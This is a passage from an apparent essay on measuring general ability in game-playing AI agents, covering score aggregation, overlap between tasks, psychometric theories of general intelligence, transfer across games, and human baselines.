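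The main practical difficulty is having too few models. With 40 models, an observed correlation of 0.4 would be compatible with a true correlation anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.63, and the range would be wider if many of the models were closely related. A quicker check is to compare one developer's models before and after a sudden improvement, such as the jump in ARC-AGI-3 scores from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra. If the score measures a broad ability to cope with the unfamiliar, Astra should also be much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at unfamiliar work outside games, and by more than its scores on written tests would suggest.

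## What overlap between games does to a total score

Suppose agent A scores 90 on a reflex game and 30 on a planning game, while agent B scores 40 and 70. A leads on average, 60 to 55. The testers then add two more planning games that are nearly identical to the first, and each agent scores the same on them as on the first. B now leads 62.5 to 45, although the testers have learned nothing new about the agents. The four games still measure only two skills, and planning now counts three times as much as reflexes.

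Tasks overlap to the extent that they require the same underlying skills, and near-copies are the extreme case. Besides distorting total scores, overlap can make a collection of separate skills look like one general ability.

### What different averages reward

One obvious response is to replace the mean, which a single enormous score can dominate. When Bellemare and colleagues compared learning methods on Atari games, one method looked far better on average than the rest purely because of its result at Zaxxon. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) gives a later example, in which two agents had human-normalised scores above 5,000% at James Bond. That one game adds about 91 percentage points to an average over 55 games.

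Such outliers don't affect the median, which is the middle score. But an agent can also score zero on nearly half the games without lowering its median. Agarwal and colleagues recommend the interquartile mean, which pools the runs from all the games, discards the lowest and highest quarters, and averages the rest. Ying and colleagues use the geometric mean, so doubling a score has the same effect whether it rises from 1 to 2 or from 50 to 100.

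The table compares these measures for three imaginary agents that each play eight games once.

| Agent | Scores | Mean | Median | Interquartile mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10, 10, 20, 30, 30, 40, 60, 1,000 | 150 | 30 | 30 | 38 |
| Q | 1, 1, 1, 75, 75, 75, 75, 75 | 47 | 75 | 56.5 | 15 |
| R | 60 in every game | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

P has the highest mean because of one very high score, and Q has the highest median because it does well in slightly more than half of the games. R ranks first on the other two measures. The geometric mean penalizes Q's three failures the most, which makes it appealing to anyone who thinks general ability means having no gaps.

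*Benchmarking the Spectrum of Agent Capabilities* (2021) uses a geometric mean to score agents in Crafter, a survival game with a list of separate achievements. It does this so that agents that explore broadly score higher, and testers don't need to know in advance which achievements are hard. But agents train to maximise reward, which is different from this score. An agent with limited capacity may earn the most reward by perfecting the easy tasks and ignoring the hard ones, and the geometric mean will then rank it low.

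Agarwal and colleagues found that several well-known Atari methods ranked differently depending on the measure used. They also calculated how far each method fell short of the human reference, giving no credit for exceeding it. By this measure, some newer methods looked less impressive because their gains came mostly from games they already played well.

However, none of these measures corrects for overlap. After the testers add the near-copies, B's median is 70 and A's is 30, so the reflex game no longer has any influence. The interquartile mean gives the same result. To correct for copies, a method has to compare the games with one another.

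### Nash averaging

Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018), in *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, propose a method that weights the games automatically. They imagine a contest in which one player picks an agent and wants a high score, while the other picks a game and wants that score to be low. Both can pick at random, with whatever probabilities they like. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing their own probabilities. The equilibrium probabilities of the games become the weights for averaging the agents' scores.

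In the two-game example, let w be the weight of the reflex game:

A's score = 90w + 30(1 − w)

B's score = 40w + 70(1 − w)

The player who picks the games wants the better of these two scores to be as low as possible. A's score rises with w and B's falls, so the best choice is w = 4/9, where both agents score 56.7. Adding two exact copies of the planning game doesn't help this player lower the score. The player can only divide the planning weight of 5/9 among three games, and both agents still score 56.7. If several sets of weights are equilibria, Balduzzi and colleagues use the most even one, which here gives each planning game 5/27.

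Balduzzi and colleagues applied the method to published results for 20 agents, including a human player and a program that presses buttons at random, on 54 Atari games. The human tied for first place with the best programs. They concluded that programs had seemed better than people on Atari because the collection has many games that suit programs and few that test specifically human skills.

That may be true, but the tie is weaker evidence than it seems. At an equilibrium, every agent that the first player might pick gets the same score. In the example, A and B tie even though their scores on both games are far apart. The human's tie therefore shows that people were much better than the programs at some games, not that they were about equally good overall.

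Nash averaging can also ignore most of the tasks in a suite. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) describes a comparison of seven prompts in which the method gave all the weight to two tasks and put the prompt that beat every other one head-to-head in last place. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) tested how well various methods recover the overall ranking of eight agents on 57 Atari games from a limited number of results, and Nash averaging did poorly. Fifteen of the games rank the agents very differently from the overall order, so a method that concentrates on those games will get that order wrong. This criticism is partly circular, because the overall order depends on which games are in the suite.

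Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that their method is based on an adversarial view and that testers may have good reasons to prefer other weights. The method also compares games using only the agents' scores. If each available agent does equally well at two quite different games, the method will count those games as copies.

Copies of agents cause a similar problem when agents play each other. Suppose A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A, each 90% of the time. All three have equal ratings under Elo, the system used in chess. Balduzzi and colleagues show that adding a second copy of C lowers A's rating by 63 points and raises B's by 63, because A and B each now play C twice as often. This could affect ratings in Kaggle Game Arena, because its 39 models come from only four companies and some are closely related. But the effect depends on circular results like these,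 and copies don't distort the ratings if stronger models beat weaker ones as often as the Elo formula predicts.

*Deviation Ratings* (Marris, Liu and colleagues, 2025) extends the protection against copies to contests with more than two players and to contests where the players' interests partly coincide. Real suites mostly contain near-copies, for which there is no exact guarantee. *Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) found that rankings from a related method changed only gradually, even with 1,000 near-duplicate prompts added, while Elo ratings became increasingly skewed.

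But removing the effect of copies isn't always right. Ying and colleagues want to weight games by how likely people are to create them and pass them on. If people make a hundred variations on Tetris, a representative sample should contain many of them, just as a representative sample of a country contains many people from its largest city. A duplicate distorts the total only if the testers meant to give each skill equal weight, and in that case they need a way to count skills.

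### Five games that predict 57

Aitchison, Sweetser and Hutter (2022), in *Atari-5*, measured how much the games in the Atari suite overlap. They collected published results for 62 learning methods and tried every possible set of five games, nearly four million sets. For each set, they fitted a formula that predicts a method's median score over 57 games from its scores on those five, using logarithms so that enormous scores wouldn't dominate. The best set was Battle Zone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q\*bert. It accounted for 98.4% of the variation in the median, and its predictions were typically within about 10% of the true figure.

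Even Name This Game alone accounted for 86.4%. The seven games in an early DQN paper, which weren't chosen by this method, accounted for only 75.6%, so a small set of convenient games can be less informative than a single well-chosen one.

Aitchison and colleagues tested the formula on a later paper that compared four methods. The predictions were too low by 19% on average, and two of the four methods swapped places in the ranking. The formula works only if developers don't tune their agents for the five games, so Aitchison and colleagues recommend a separate set of games for development.

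Some of the overlap is redundancy. The two most closely correlated games, Alien and Ms. Pacman, have nearly the same rules and different graphics. But the five predictive games include a tank battle, a basketball match and a game about hopping around a pyramid. They also accounted for 71.5% of the variation in scores across all the individual games. Since they look so different, one possible explanation is that they all measure a common ability.

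Differences in practice could also explain the correlations, as differences in size can among language models. The 62 methods range from shallow networks to Agent57, and the amount of practice behind the best results grew more than a thousandfold in five years. Comparing methods that had equal practice would show how much of the correlation remains.

The formula predicts scores poorly for games such as Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are hard to find. Most methods score close to random play on these games, which leaves little variation to predict, so the failures are only weak evidence against a common ability. Skiing is stronger evidence, because its scores correlate *negatively* with those of several other games, including Frostbite (−0.55). In Skiing, the whole score arrives at the end, and agents easily learn to race to the finish and accept the penalties for missed gates. Being good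 at Frostbite evidently doesn't help a method avoid learning this strategy.

Atari-5 therefore shows that 57 games provide much less than 57 games' worth of independent evidence about these methods. It can't show whether the cause is similarity between the games, a common ability or unequal practice.

### The novelty test in ARC-AGI-3

Designers can try to keep overlap out of the suite instead of correcting for it afterwards. For *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation compared the programs that solve its games. If one program can solve two games and is at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together, the games are probably too alike.

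Suppose the solutions to two games are each 1,000 characters long, or 2,000 when joined. The pair fails if a single program of 1,000 characters or fewer solves both. If the shortest such program has 1,300 characters, the pair passes, because the program is only 35% shorter than the joined solutions. The two solutions still share about 700 of their 1,000 characters, so the rule is lenient and mainly catches games that are almost the same.

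The rule is even more lenient when the solutions differ in length. If one game needs at least 400 characters and the other at least 1,600, a program that solves both needs at least 1,600, which is well over half of the combined 2,000. This pair always passes, even if everything in the smaller game also appears in the larger one. A stricter rule would compare the shared part with the shorter solution.

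This approach has the advantage of not depending on which agents exist, because program length is a property of the games. Factor analysis and Nash averaging both infer similarity from agents' scores. Program length also measures similarity between solutions, not between the ways a player might discover them, so two games can count as dissimilar even if both require careful experiments and a good memory. This is useful in a test of general ability, because the designers want games that have little in common except the abilities needed to work them out.

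### How overlap can create a general factor

Even so, a correlation between such games wouldn't show that one general ability causes it. Psychologists have known this since Thomson's *A Hierarchy without a General Factor* (1916) challenged Charles Spearman's evidence for general intelligence.

Imagine that performance depends on 100 independent mental processes, so that being good at one says nothing about being good at another. Each test draws on 60 of them at random, and a person's score is the sum of their strengths in those 60. Any process in the first test has a 60% chance of being in the second, so two tests share 36 on average. If all the processes vary equally, the correlation is:

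correlation = shared processes / √(processes in test 1 × processes in test 2)

Every pair of tests will therefore have a correlation of about 36 / √(60 × 60), or 0.6. Factor analysis will find one factor that accounts for about 60% of the variation, although the example includes no general ability.

Thomson demonstrated the point with dice. He designed ten imaginary "tests", each the total of a particular set of dice. Of the 145 dice, 109 counted towards only one test and the other 36 towards between two and five. He and his students threw all 145 dice 36 times, to represent a class of 36 boys. He then applied Spearman's criterion, which should give a value near 1 if there is a general factor. The average was 1.04, even though no die counted towards all ten tests.

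He also worked out the correlations his dice should produce in the long run and compared them with a set that did contain a general factor. The two sets differed by 0.016 on average, and he calculated that it would take more than a thousand test-takers to begin to tell them apart. A factor analysis of 156 language models, which is large by current standards, would fall well short of that number.

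Thomson warned readers not to conclude that general ability is a fiction. He argued that the correlations are compatible with both general ability and his own theory. *Measuring mental capacity* fits a modern version of his theory to data and also concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable but imply very different things about the brain.

Tredoux (2025), in *A Gaggle of g's*, replies that Thomson's theory is Spearman's idea restated from a different starting point. This is partly right. In the example with 100 processes, the factor corresponds to a person's total strength across all of them, and someone with a high total will tend to do well at any new test drawn from the same pool. The total is general in that sense and useful for prediction, but it has no causal role of its own. van der Maas, Kan and colleagues (2017), in *Network Models for Cognitive Development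 and Intelligence*, compare two kinds of measurement. Temperature causes the readings on a set of thermometers, whereas an economic index only summarises how companies are doing. Spearman's factor is supposed to be a cause, like temperature, while Thomson's is a summary, like the index.

### Process overlap theory and mutualism

Thomson never said what his processes were, and his theory doesn't explain why verbal tests correlate more strongly with one another than with spatial ones. Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway developed process overlap theory to fill these gaps. In this theory, many tests draw on the processes that control attention, such as keeping a goal in mind or ignoring distractions. Narrower processes, such as verbal or spatial ones, matter for fewer tests, and no single process is necessary for every item on every test (Conway, Kovacs and colleagues, 2021, *Individual Differences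 in Attention and Intelligence*).

Thomson added the processes up, so a strength in one could make up for a weakness in any other. In process overlap theory, a strength can make up for a weakness only within the same domain. If a puzzle has a spatial part and an attention part, the chance of solving it is the chance of managing the spatial part times the chance of managing the attention part. Someone with a 90% chance on the spatial part and a 50% chance on the attention part will succeed 45% of the time, and perfect spatial skill would raise this only to 50%. *In Search of the Executive Cognitive Processes Proposed by Process-Overlap Theory* describes a stricter version, in which one attention process can't make up for another either. Conway and colleagues admit that they don't yet know exactly what the attention processes are.

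The theory is about people, but agents can have bottlenecks of the same kind, such as misreading the screen. If developers fix that one fault, a model's scores will rise across the whole suite, and the improvement will look like a jump in general ability.

Mutualism, proposed by van der Maas and colleagues, does without shared processes altogether. Abilities start out independent but help one another to grow, as a larger vocabulary makes it easier to learn to reason and better reasoning makes it easier to learn words. In their model, each ability stops growing when:

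final level = its own limit + the help it gets from the other abilities

Suppose two abilities each have a limit of 10, and each raises the other by 0.2 times its own level. Both end up at 12.5. If a person's limit for the first ability is 20 instead, the first reaches about 22.9 and the second about 14.6, although the second's own limit is still 10. People with a high limit for one ability will therefore tend to be better at the other, even when the limits are unrelated. If all the abilities raise one another equally, the model predicts exactly the same pattern of correlations as a single general factor.

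Mutualism makes a prediction about change over time, and that prediction has some direct support. *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning Supports Cognitive Development During Late Adolescence* followed people aged 14 to 25 and tested 566 of them twice, about a year and a half apart. Those with larger vocabularies gained more in reasoning, and those who reasoned better gained more vocabulary. A model in which the two abilities help each other fitted these changes better than one with a single general factor. Kievit, Hofman and Nation (2019), in *Mutualistic Coupling Between Vocabulary and Reasoning in Young Children*, found the same in 227 children aged 6 to 8. Both studies cover only two abilities, so they don't show that mutual help explains the whole general factor.

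### Which data could separate overlap from a general ability

Repeated play might help settle the question, though more correlations of the usual kind won't. *The Thomson Ability-Sampling Model* (2010) points out that if one factor determines everybody's expected scores, those scores must lie along a straight line when plotted against each other, whereas Thomson's model has no such restriction. Researchers can average out luck by giving an agent the same test a thousand times, which they can't do with a person. But Spearman also allowed for skills specific to each test, which would move the scores off the line too, so scores off the line would rule out only the simplest version of his theory.

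A better approach would be to vary the overlap deliberately. Suppose two games each draw on 40 independent processes. On Thomson's theory, their correlation should be 0.6 if they share 24 processes, 0.3 if they share 12, and 0 if they share none. If a general ability also accounts for 30% of the variation in each game, the correlation should never fall below 0.3. The agents would need similar amounts of training, since differences in training could also keep the correlation above zero.

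It is hard to make games that require no skills in common. Van der Maas and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a test that measures only one thing, and every game requires the player to at least take in the situation and choose a permitted action. Researchers could reduce this overlap by presenting one game as text and another as images. They could also measure the remaining shared skills separately and check whether scores on the games still correlate among agents with equal levels of those skills.

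Agents also allow experiments that would be impossible with people. If a new model improves at every game, researchers can give the old and new models the same positions as text. If most of the improvement disappears, better screen reading was probably the cause. If the improvement stays about the same, a broader ability becomes more plausible, though the games may share some other bottleneck.

Testing mutualism requires a different kind of data, because it concerns how abilities develop. Developers save copies of a model at many points during training, and they could use these to test whether a high score on one set of games predicts faster improvement on another set later. They would have to keep the mixture of training material constant. Otherwise, one ability might rise before another only because the developers added material for it first.

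## Whether skill carries over to new games and beyond games

Practice at one game may not help an agent at another game that requires the same skill, because the agent may learn the skill in a form that works only in the first game. Transfer is the effect of learning one task on performance at another. It is called near transfer if the tasks are similar, such as two levels of one game, and far transfer if they are not, such as chess and school mathematics. Researchers have no agreed scale of similarity, so they may disagree about whether a result shows near or far transfer.

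### How to measure transfer

A good score at a new game doesn't prove transfer, since the agent might have done just as well without its earlier training. Measuring transfer requires comparing the scores of two agents that are identical except that one has already trained on something else. Both must get the same amount of experience with the new game.

| Hours spent on the new game | Agent with earlier training | Agent without it |
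|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 5 |
| 5 | 45 | 25 |
| 10 | 60 | 45 |
| 20 | 70 | 70 |

The first agent starts 15 points ahead and reaches a score of 45 in half the time, but after 20 hours its earlier training makes no difference. A researcher who tested only at the start would therefore find transfer that one who tested only at the end would miss. Transfer can also be negative, when habits from the old game make the agent worse at the new one.

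The two agents have equal experience of the new game, but the first has more experience overall. This is acceptable when testing whether skill carries over. Chollet's measure of intelligence, however, divides by priors and experience, so the earlier training also has to count against the first agent. Almost any extra training might help a little, so a stricter comparison would give the second agent an equal amount of training on something unrelated.

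### Agents that learned one game too narrowly

In the years after DQN, agents often did poorly even on games very similar to those they had trained on. In *Schema Networks*, Kansky, Silver and colleagues (2017) trained a leading reinforcement-learning method on Breakout and then altered the game slightly, such as by moving the paddle closer to the bricks or adding a wall that the ball couldn't break. A person would hardly notice the first change, but the trained agent played far worse. The researchers' own program, which learned how objects affect one another, did much better, though they gave it the objects in each scene so it didn't have to find them in the picture.

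*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) introduced Procgen, a suite of 16 simple games whose levels a program generates. Researchers can therefore train an agent on a fixed number of levels and test it on new ones from the same game. Agents trained on a few hundred levels did much better on those than on new ones. In some games, they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to close the gap. Moving to new levels of the same game is about the smallest transfer possible, because the rules, graphics and goals stay the same.

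Language models can have similar weaknesses. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) reports that, in one test, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.997 out of 1 for ordinary checkers and 0.999 for a version with new goals, but only 0.530 for a version called "checkersSmall". A smaller board should, if anything, be easier, and two much weaker models scored higher on it than on the standard game. Gemini may have scored lower because it relied on its knowledge of the standard board. The model dates from 2025, and current ones may not have this problem.

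### Training on many games

If agents overfit to the games they train on, an obvious remedy is to train them on many more. For *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, DeepMind's Open-Ended Learning Team (2021) trained agents on about 700,000 games in XLand, a simulated world of simple coloured objects. A program generates both the landscape and the goals, such as getting one object next to another while an opponent tries to prevent it. With roughly 30 minutes of further training, the agents learned difficult new tasks that agents starting from scratch couldn't learn in the same time.

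Its successor AdA, described by DeepMind's Adaptive Agent Team (2023) in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*, could learn new tasks without further training of its network. It had a memory of its recent attempts, and its training had rewarded it for using them to do better on the next one. Some tasks had hidden rules about what happens when two objects touch, which the agent had to discover by experiment. On new tasks, it improved within minutes, about as fast as human players. But all the tasks took place in the same kind of world, with the same controls and similar objects, so the experiment couldn't show whether AdA's way of investigating would work in a very different game, such as Tetris.

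Later projects moved to commercial games. In *SIMA 2*, Google DeepMind's SIMA Team (2025) trained a version of the Gemini language model on recordings of people playing, then with reinforcement learning. The agent sees the screen, receives an instruction such as "gather wood", and uses a keyboard and mouse. The team tested it on two games not used in this training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA. It beat the original SIMA by more than 10 percentage points on both, and in Minecraft it completed tasks from 26 of the 50 types.

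This is an advance, but it doesn't isolate transfer, because SIMA 2 has both more game training than its predecessor and a much better language model. That model, Gemini, had also been trained on a great deal of text about Minecraft. Without game training, Gemini models succeeded only 3.2% to 7.0% of the time on the games used to train SIMA 2, so learning to use the controls was evidently essential. Testing those models on ASKA and Minecraft would show how much the game training helped with unfamiliar games.

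The SIMA Team also tested people who had never played the two games. On their first attempts, these people succeeded at 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of a sample of the ASKA tasks, and the team suggests that SIMA 2's first attempts are approaching this level. The team had to use first attempts because people stopped being novices after two or three tasks. The comparison therefore leaves out how fast people improve, which may be their main advantage. SIMA 2 also improved at ASKA with practice, using tasks and scores that Gemini supplied, but it did so over repeated rounds of training rather than within a couple of tasks.

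*Game-TARS* (ByteDance Seed, 2025) provides a more direct comparison, using an agent that also plays by keyboard and mouse. The agent's success rate in Minecraft rose from 42% to 65% after its training was expanded with 200 billion tokens (word fragments and similar units of data) from other games. Adding images, text and recordings of other computer work raised it to 72%. The agent had the same Minecraft data each time, so the gains came from the other data, although it also had more training in total.

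Game-TARS also played four browser games it had never seen and beat first-time human players at two of them. That result is much weaker because the researchers compared the agent's best of five runs with the best scores of a few people, two of the games lasted only 20 seconds, and the software paused play while the agent computed its next action.

*NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026) most closely matches the definition of transfer. The researchers trained an agent to imitate the players in 40,000 hours of online videos covering more than 1,000 games. The videos show the player's controller in a corner of the screen, so a program could work out which buttons the player was pressing. For each of two games, the researchers left the game out of the initial training, then trained the agent briefly on it. They compared the agent with an identical network trained on that game from scratch,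 using the same data and amount of computation.

The earlier training raised success rates by an average of 10% in a dungeon game seen from above and 25% in a three-dimensional action game. These are relative gains, so a 25% increase would raise a success rate from 40% to 50%. In the action game, with 30 hours of data, the gain was 52% for combat, 25% for navigation and only 5% for tasks that relied on mechanics specific to that game. Magne and colleagues conclude that common patterns of play transfer, but that an agent still has to learn unusual mechanics in the new game. Most action games involve fighting and moving around, so the large gains are probably near transfer, even though the game was new.

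NitroGen reacts to one image at a time and can't plan far ahead. An agent that reasons about what it sees might carry more of its skill over to new games, because it could work out an unusual mechanic instead of having to recognise it.

### Carrying over the ability to write programs

*Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (Qiu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study from November, partly supports this. It compared two ways of learning an unfamiliar game that keeps running while the agent thinks. In the first, a small model chooses every action itself. The researchers trained it on 395 browser games, by having it imitate a larger model and then by reinforcement learning, and tested it on tasks from GameWorld's separate set of games.

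On 31 of these tasks, the model's average progress towards the goal rose from 5.1% to 17.7% after imitation and to 21.8% after reinforcement learning. Much of the first gain came from learning to reply with valid commands, which rose from fewer than 1% of the model's replies to about 98%. Reinforcement learning left that share almost unchanged, so the second gain is better evidence that skill at the 395 games carried over, although more than half of that gain came from three simulation tasks.

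Further training on one new game, Stack, helped little. In Stack, the player drops moving blocks onto a tower, and the game cuts off any part that overhangs. The model's average tower height rose from 1.75 layers to 3.25, out of a target of 30. In a simulated version of the game, a human-written program completed the tower in 14 of 16 attempts.

In the second approach, a larger model writes a program to play the game, watches the program play for a minute, and revises it, making up to eight attempts. In the running game Edge Surf, where the target was 800 points, one model's first program scored 751 and its revision scored 893. Across all 170 GameWorld tasks, the programs averaged 47.8% progress, compared with 30.9% for the small model playing directly. Part of this difference comes from counting only the best attempt, and part from using a larger model. When the larger model played the 31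 tasks directly, it averaged 26.5%, compared with 32.3% for its programs, but the uncertainty was large enough that the true difference could be zero.

Lehrach and colleagues (2026), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used a related method for board and card games. A language model writes a program that simulates the rules, and a conventional planning algorithm uses the simulation to choose moves. They tested the method on ten games, including four invented for the study, and it did at least as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. *Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) found that training a small model with reinforcement learning to write such simulations for some games generally made its programs follow the rules of other games more accurately. The exception was Quadranto, where some programs failed to detect the end of the game.

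When a system writes a separate program for each game, its skill at programming and interpreting evidence carries over to new games, but its knowledge of a particular game is stored in a program that is useless for any other. People do something similar when they study an unfamiliar game and work out a strategy for it. A test for habits of play shared across games would miss this kind of transfer.

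### Togelius's challenge

Julian Togelius, who studies games and AI at New York University, argued in a 2026 paper with several colleagues that no existing system can learn an arbitrary new video game in about the time a skilled person takes. NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the argument, which covers three kinds of agent. Reinforcement learning produces specialised agents that can fail when a game's colours or positions change. Planning programs are more general but need a fast, accurate simulation of the game, which most modern video games don't provide. Language models do surprisingly badly at unfamiliar games, and when they succeed at famous ones, it is often because engineers built software for that game.

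Togelius and his colleagues propose testing whether an agent can win the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store without having trained on any of them, and after only as much play as a person would need. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, they wrote that researchers are "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this. Ying and colleagues drew on the same stores for their AI GameStore, but they used two-minute imitations of the games, whereas a skilled person may spend tens of hours on a full game.

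DQN's 38 days of practice per Atari game show how slowly reinforcement-learning agents can learn. A comparison in the Popular Science article is weaker evidence, because it sets the time an agent takes to finish a game against the time people take to figure out the mechanics. The agent may need four million key presses, or about 37 hours of continuous play, while people usually figure out even new mechanics in under 10 hours. A person might well need 37 hours to finish the game too.

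The paper's claim about language models has dated faster. It says that giving one a game it hasn't seen leads to "almost certain failure". Togelius said much the same in NYU Tandon's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*, after he and his colleagues adapted an older benchmark for language models: "They absolutely suck. All of them." That fairly described many earlier results, including those of Li and colleagues, whose study he co-wrote. It no longer fits ARC-AGI-3, where the best models score around 80% on private games that come without instructions.

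GPT-5.6 Sol's success at Slay the Spire 2 is another exception. It beat a daily challenge in which the player fights a series of enemies with cards and collects new cards along the way. According to *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, the game came out only in March, too late for the model to have simply memorised advice about it.

But the model may have learned a lot from the first Slay the Spire, which it had also beaten and which people have discussed online for years. In *After close to 140 hours with it*, Harvey Randall of PC Gamer recalls that a colleague thought the second game felt closer to a remake than a sequel, though Randall disagrees. Even if it is a true sequel, the win shows only near transfer, meaning transfer between similar tasks. It is also a single success, and OpenAI doesn't report how many attempts it took. The win refutes the claim that a language model will almost certainly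 fail at any game newer than its training data, but it is little evidence of how a model would do at a game with no well-known predecessor.

Neither result meets the full challenge. ARC-AGI-3's games are small, and both they and Slay the Spire 2 are turn-based, whereas many popular games require quick reactions and some have no clear goal. Writing in August about Google DeepMind's work, Moufarek and Bolton still treated a truly general game-playing agent as hypothetical, saying it "would" be useful to developers.

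Togelius's challenge is only one possible standard. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a survey of researchers, asked about a much easier one: playing a randomly selected computer game about as well as a human novice after less than 10 minutes of play. The programs in Qiu and colleagues' study had at most nine minutes of experience of each game, including a short initial recording. They got almost halfway through the tasks on average, but without scores from human novices, we can't tell whether they met the survey's standard. GameWorld also includes famous games such as 2048, which were surely covered in the training data of the model that wrote the programs. An agent that learned the basics quickly and then stopped improving could meet the survey's standard but fail Togelius's.

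Togelius and his colleagues also suggest that language models are good at programming because it is a kind of game, with clear rules and immediate feedback, on which they have trained extensively. If so, a model can use its strongest skill on a game it hasn't trained on by turning that game into a programming problem. This may work less well where success is hard to define or a program can't easily read the screen.

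### Does game training improve anything besides games?

Liu, Guertler and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, trained a small language model by having it play Kuhn poker, a simplified version of poker with only three cards, against itself. They reported that its scores rose by 8.6% in mathematics and 8.4% in general reasoning, although it had practised neither. Training it to imitate 25,000 expert games helped less. The researchers think the model learned habits of reasoning that are useful in both settings, such as considering each case in turn and estimating probabilities. *lmgame-Bench* likewise found that training on one game helped with other games and with planning problems.

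These results may not show far transfer, because reinforcement learning can raise mathematics scores even when it teaches nothing. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao, Li and colleagues rewarded a model from the same Qwen family at random while it worked on mathematics problems. Its score on a standard test rose by 21 percentage points, compared with 29 when they rewarded correct answers. The training had apparently made the model use methods it already knew, and most other families of model gained little. The comparison with expert games in *SPIRAL* shows that not every exposure to poker works as well, but a control group with random rewards would be needed to rule out the same effect there.

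Training on thousands of hours of varied games didn't make SIMA 2 better at reasoning in general. In relative terms, it scored 8% lower than the original model on a programming test, 15% lower in competition mathematics and 20% lower on difficult science questions. The SIMA Team had mixed ordinary training material with the game data to prevent such losses. The team considers them modest, given that an agent trained only on actions can lose the ability to hold a conversation.

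*SPIRAL* rewarded a model for winning games by writing out its reasoning, which is also how the model solves mathematics problems, whereas SIMA 2 mostly learned which keys people press. Whether game training helps elsewhere may therefore depend less on the game than on what the agent has to do to win.

### Chess lessons and video games for people

People have long hoped that chess makes children better at thinking in general. Sala and Gobet (2016), in *Do the benefits of chess instruction transfer to academic and cognitive skills?*, combined the results of 24 studies. Children who took chess lessons scored about 0.34 standard deviations higher afterwards than those who didn't. A gain of this size would move a child from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd.

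Most of the studies, however, compared chess lessons with ordinary school. Children in a chess programme also get an enthusiastic teacher and a break from routine, and they may try harder because they expect to improve. Separating these effects from those of chess itself requires a control group that takes up another new activity, such as checkers. In *Does Far Transfer Exist?*, Sala and Gobet (2017) reviewed research on chess, music and memory training and found that better-designed studies tended to find smaller benefits.

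Results for video games are similar. *Video game training does not enhance cognitive ability* (Sala, Tatlidil and Gobet, 2018) reported little or no effect on general abilities. A later review of many such analyses concluded that the average far transfer from cognitive training is about zero after accounting for placebo effects and journals' tendency to publish positive results. Near transfer does occur, for example when people who practise one memory task get better at similar ones.

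One reason chess skill may not carry over to algebra is that chess masters' memory is good for familiar patterns of pieces, which don't occur in algebra. Masters can remember a position from a real game after a few seconds' glance, but they lose nearly all of their advantage over weaker players when the pieces are arranged at random.

### What little far transfer means for a test

Becoming a chess grandmaster doesn't seem to make a person much better at anything else, and nobody concludes from this that grandmasters lack general intelligence. People would fail a test that required game training to improve unrelated skills. The fact that AlphaGo became the world's best Go player without getting better at anything else therefore isn't enough to show that it lacks general intelligence.

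A better argument for the critic is that AlphaGo couldn't learn French, or even checkers, without engineers building and training another system. A chess grandmaster can learn French, even though chess doesn't help. People show general ability by learning many unrelated things, whether or not learning one helps with the others. This fits Quiroga and colleagues' finding that students who did well at unfamiliar video games also tended to do well on intelligence tests, although playing such games hardly raises intelligence. A game suite should therefore measure how well an agent learns each new game.

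Coaching can raise a person's score on an intelligence test without making them more intelligent. Similarly, if a developer trains a model on thousands of games and its score on a suite of games doubles while nothing else improves, the score has become a worse measure of general ability. Evidence of little far transfer is therefore a reason to distrust comparisons between models with different amounts of game training.

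Training may not affect machines as it affects people, though. A few months of chess lessons are a small addition to the education of a child who can already learn, whereas a language model's abilities come from training. SIMA 2 draws on information about Minecraft from Gemini's training, which suggests that training on text helps with games. Broad enough training on games could therefore conceivably help with other things.

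### An experiment on transfer

Most studies so far have changed several things at once or tested very few new games. A better experiment would start with four copies of the same model. The first would get no further training. The second would train on several hundred varied games, the third would train on programming and mathematics using the same amount of computation as the second, and the fourth would train on games very similar to some of the test games.

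Each copy would then spend up to 40 hours on each of 30 new, private games, and the researchers would record its score throughout. Some of the games should resemble the training games, and others should differ in rules, appearance and pace. The copies would also learn tasks that aren't games, such as using an invented programming language or running a simulated laboratory. *DiG-bench* counts a person's play as a first attempt only if they have had no earlier exposure to the game, and the researchers should apply the same rule to the models.

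The fourth copy shows whether the experiment can detect transfer, since it should do well at the games related to its training. Suppose the second copy scores 20 points more than the first on the most unusual games. If the third copy scores 18 points more than the first, most of the benefit comes from extra training of any kind. If it scores only 2 points more, training on games has taught the model something that carries over to very different games. The tasks outside games would show whether the benefit extends further, and the scores over time would show whether the model learns faster or only starts from a better position.

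This would settle whether game training transfers. Finding out whether a game suite measures general ability would still require comparing many models on games and other work. Even if game training had no effect outside games, the models that learn games fastest could also learn other tasks fastest, as seems to be the case in people.

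## Comparing agents with human players

An agent plays "at human level" only relative to particular people with a certain amount of practice, playing under certain conditions. If testers choose other people, or give them more time, an agent can go from far better than humans to far worse without playing any differently.

### One games tester and 57 Atari games

The usual human baseline for Atari comes from the professional games tester whom Mnih and colleagues compared with DQN. The tester played each game roughly 20 times for up to five minutes, without sound or pausing. Mnih and colleagues set human level at 75% of the tester's score, which DQN reached on 59% of the games. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* counts only the games in which DQN outscored the tester, and so gives a figure of 47%.

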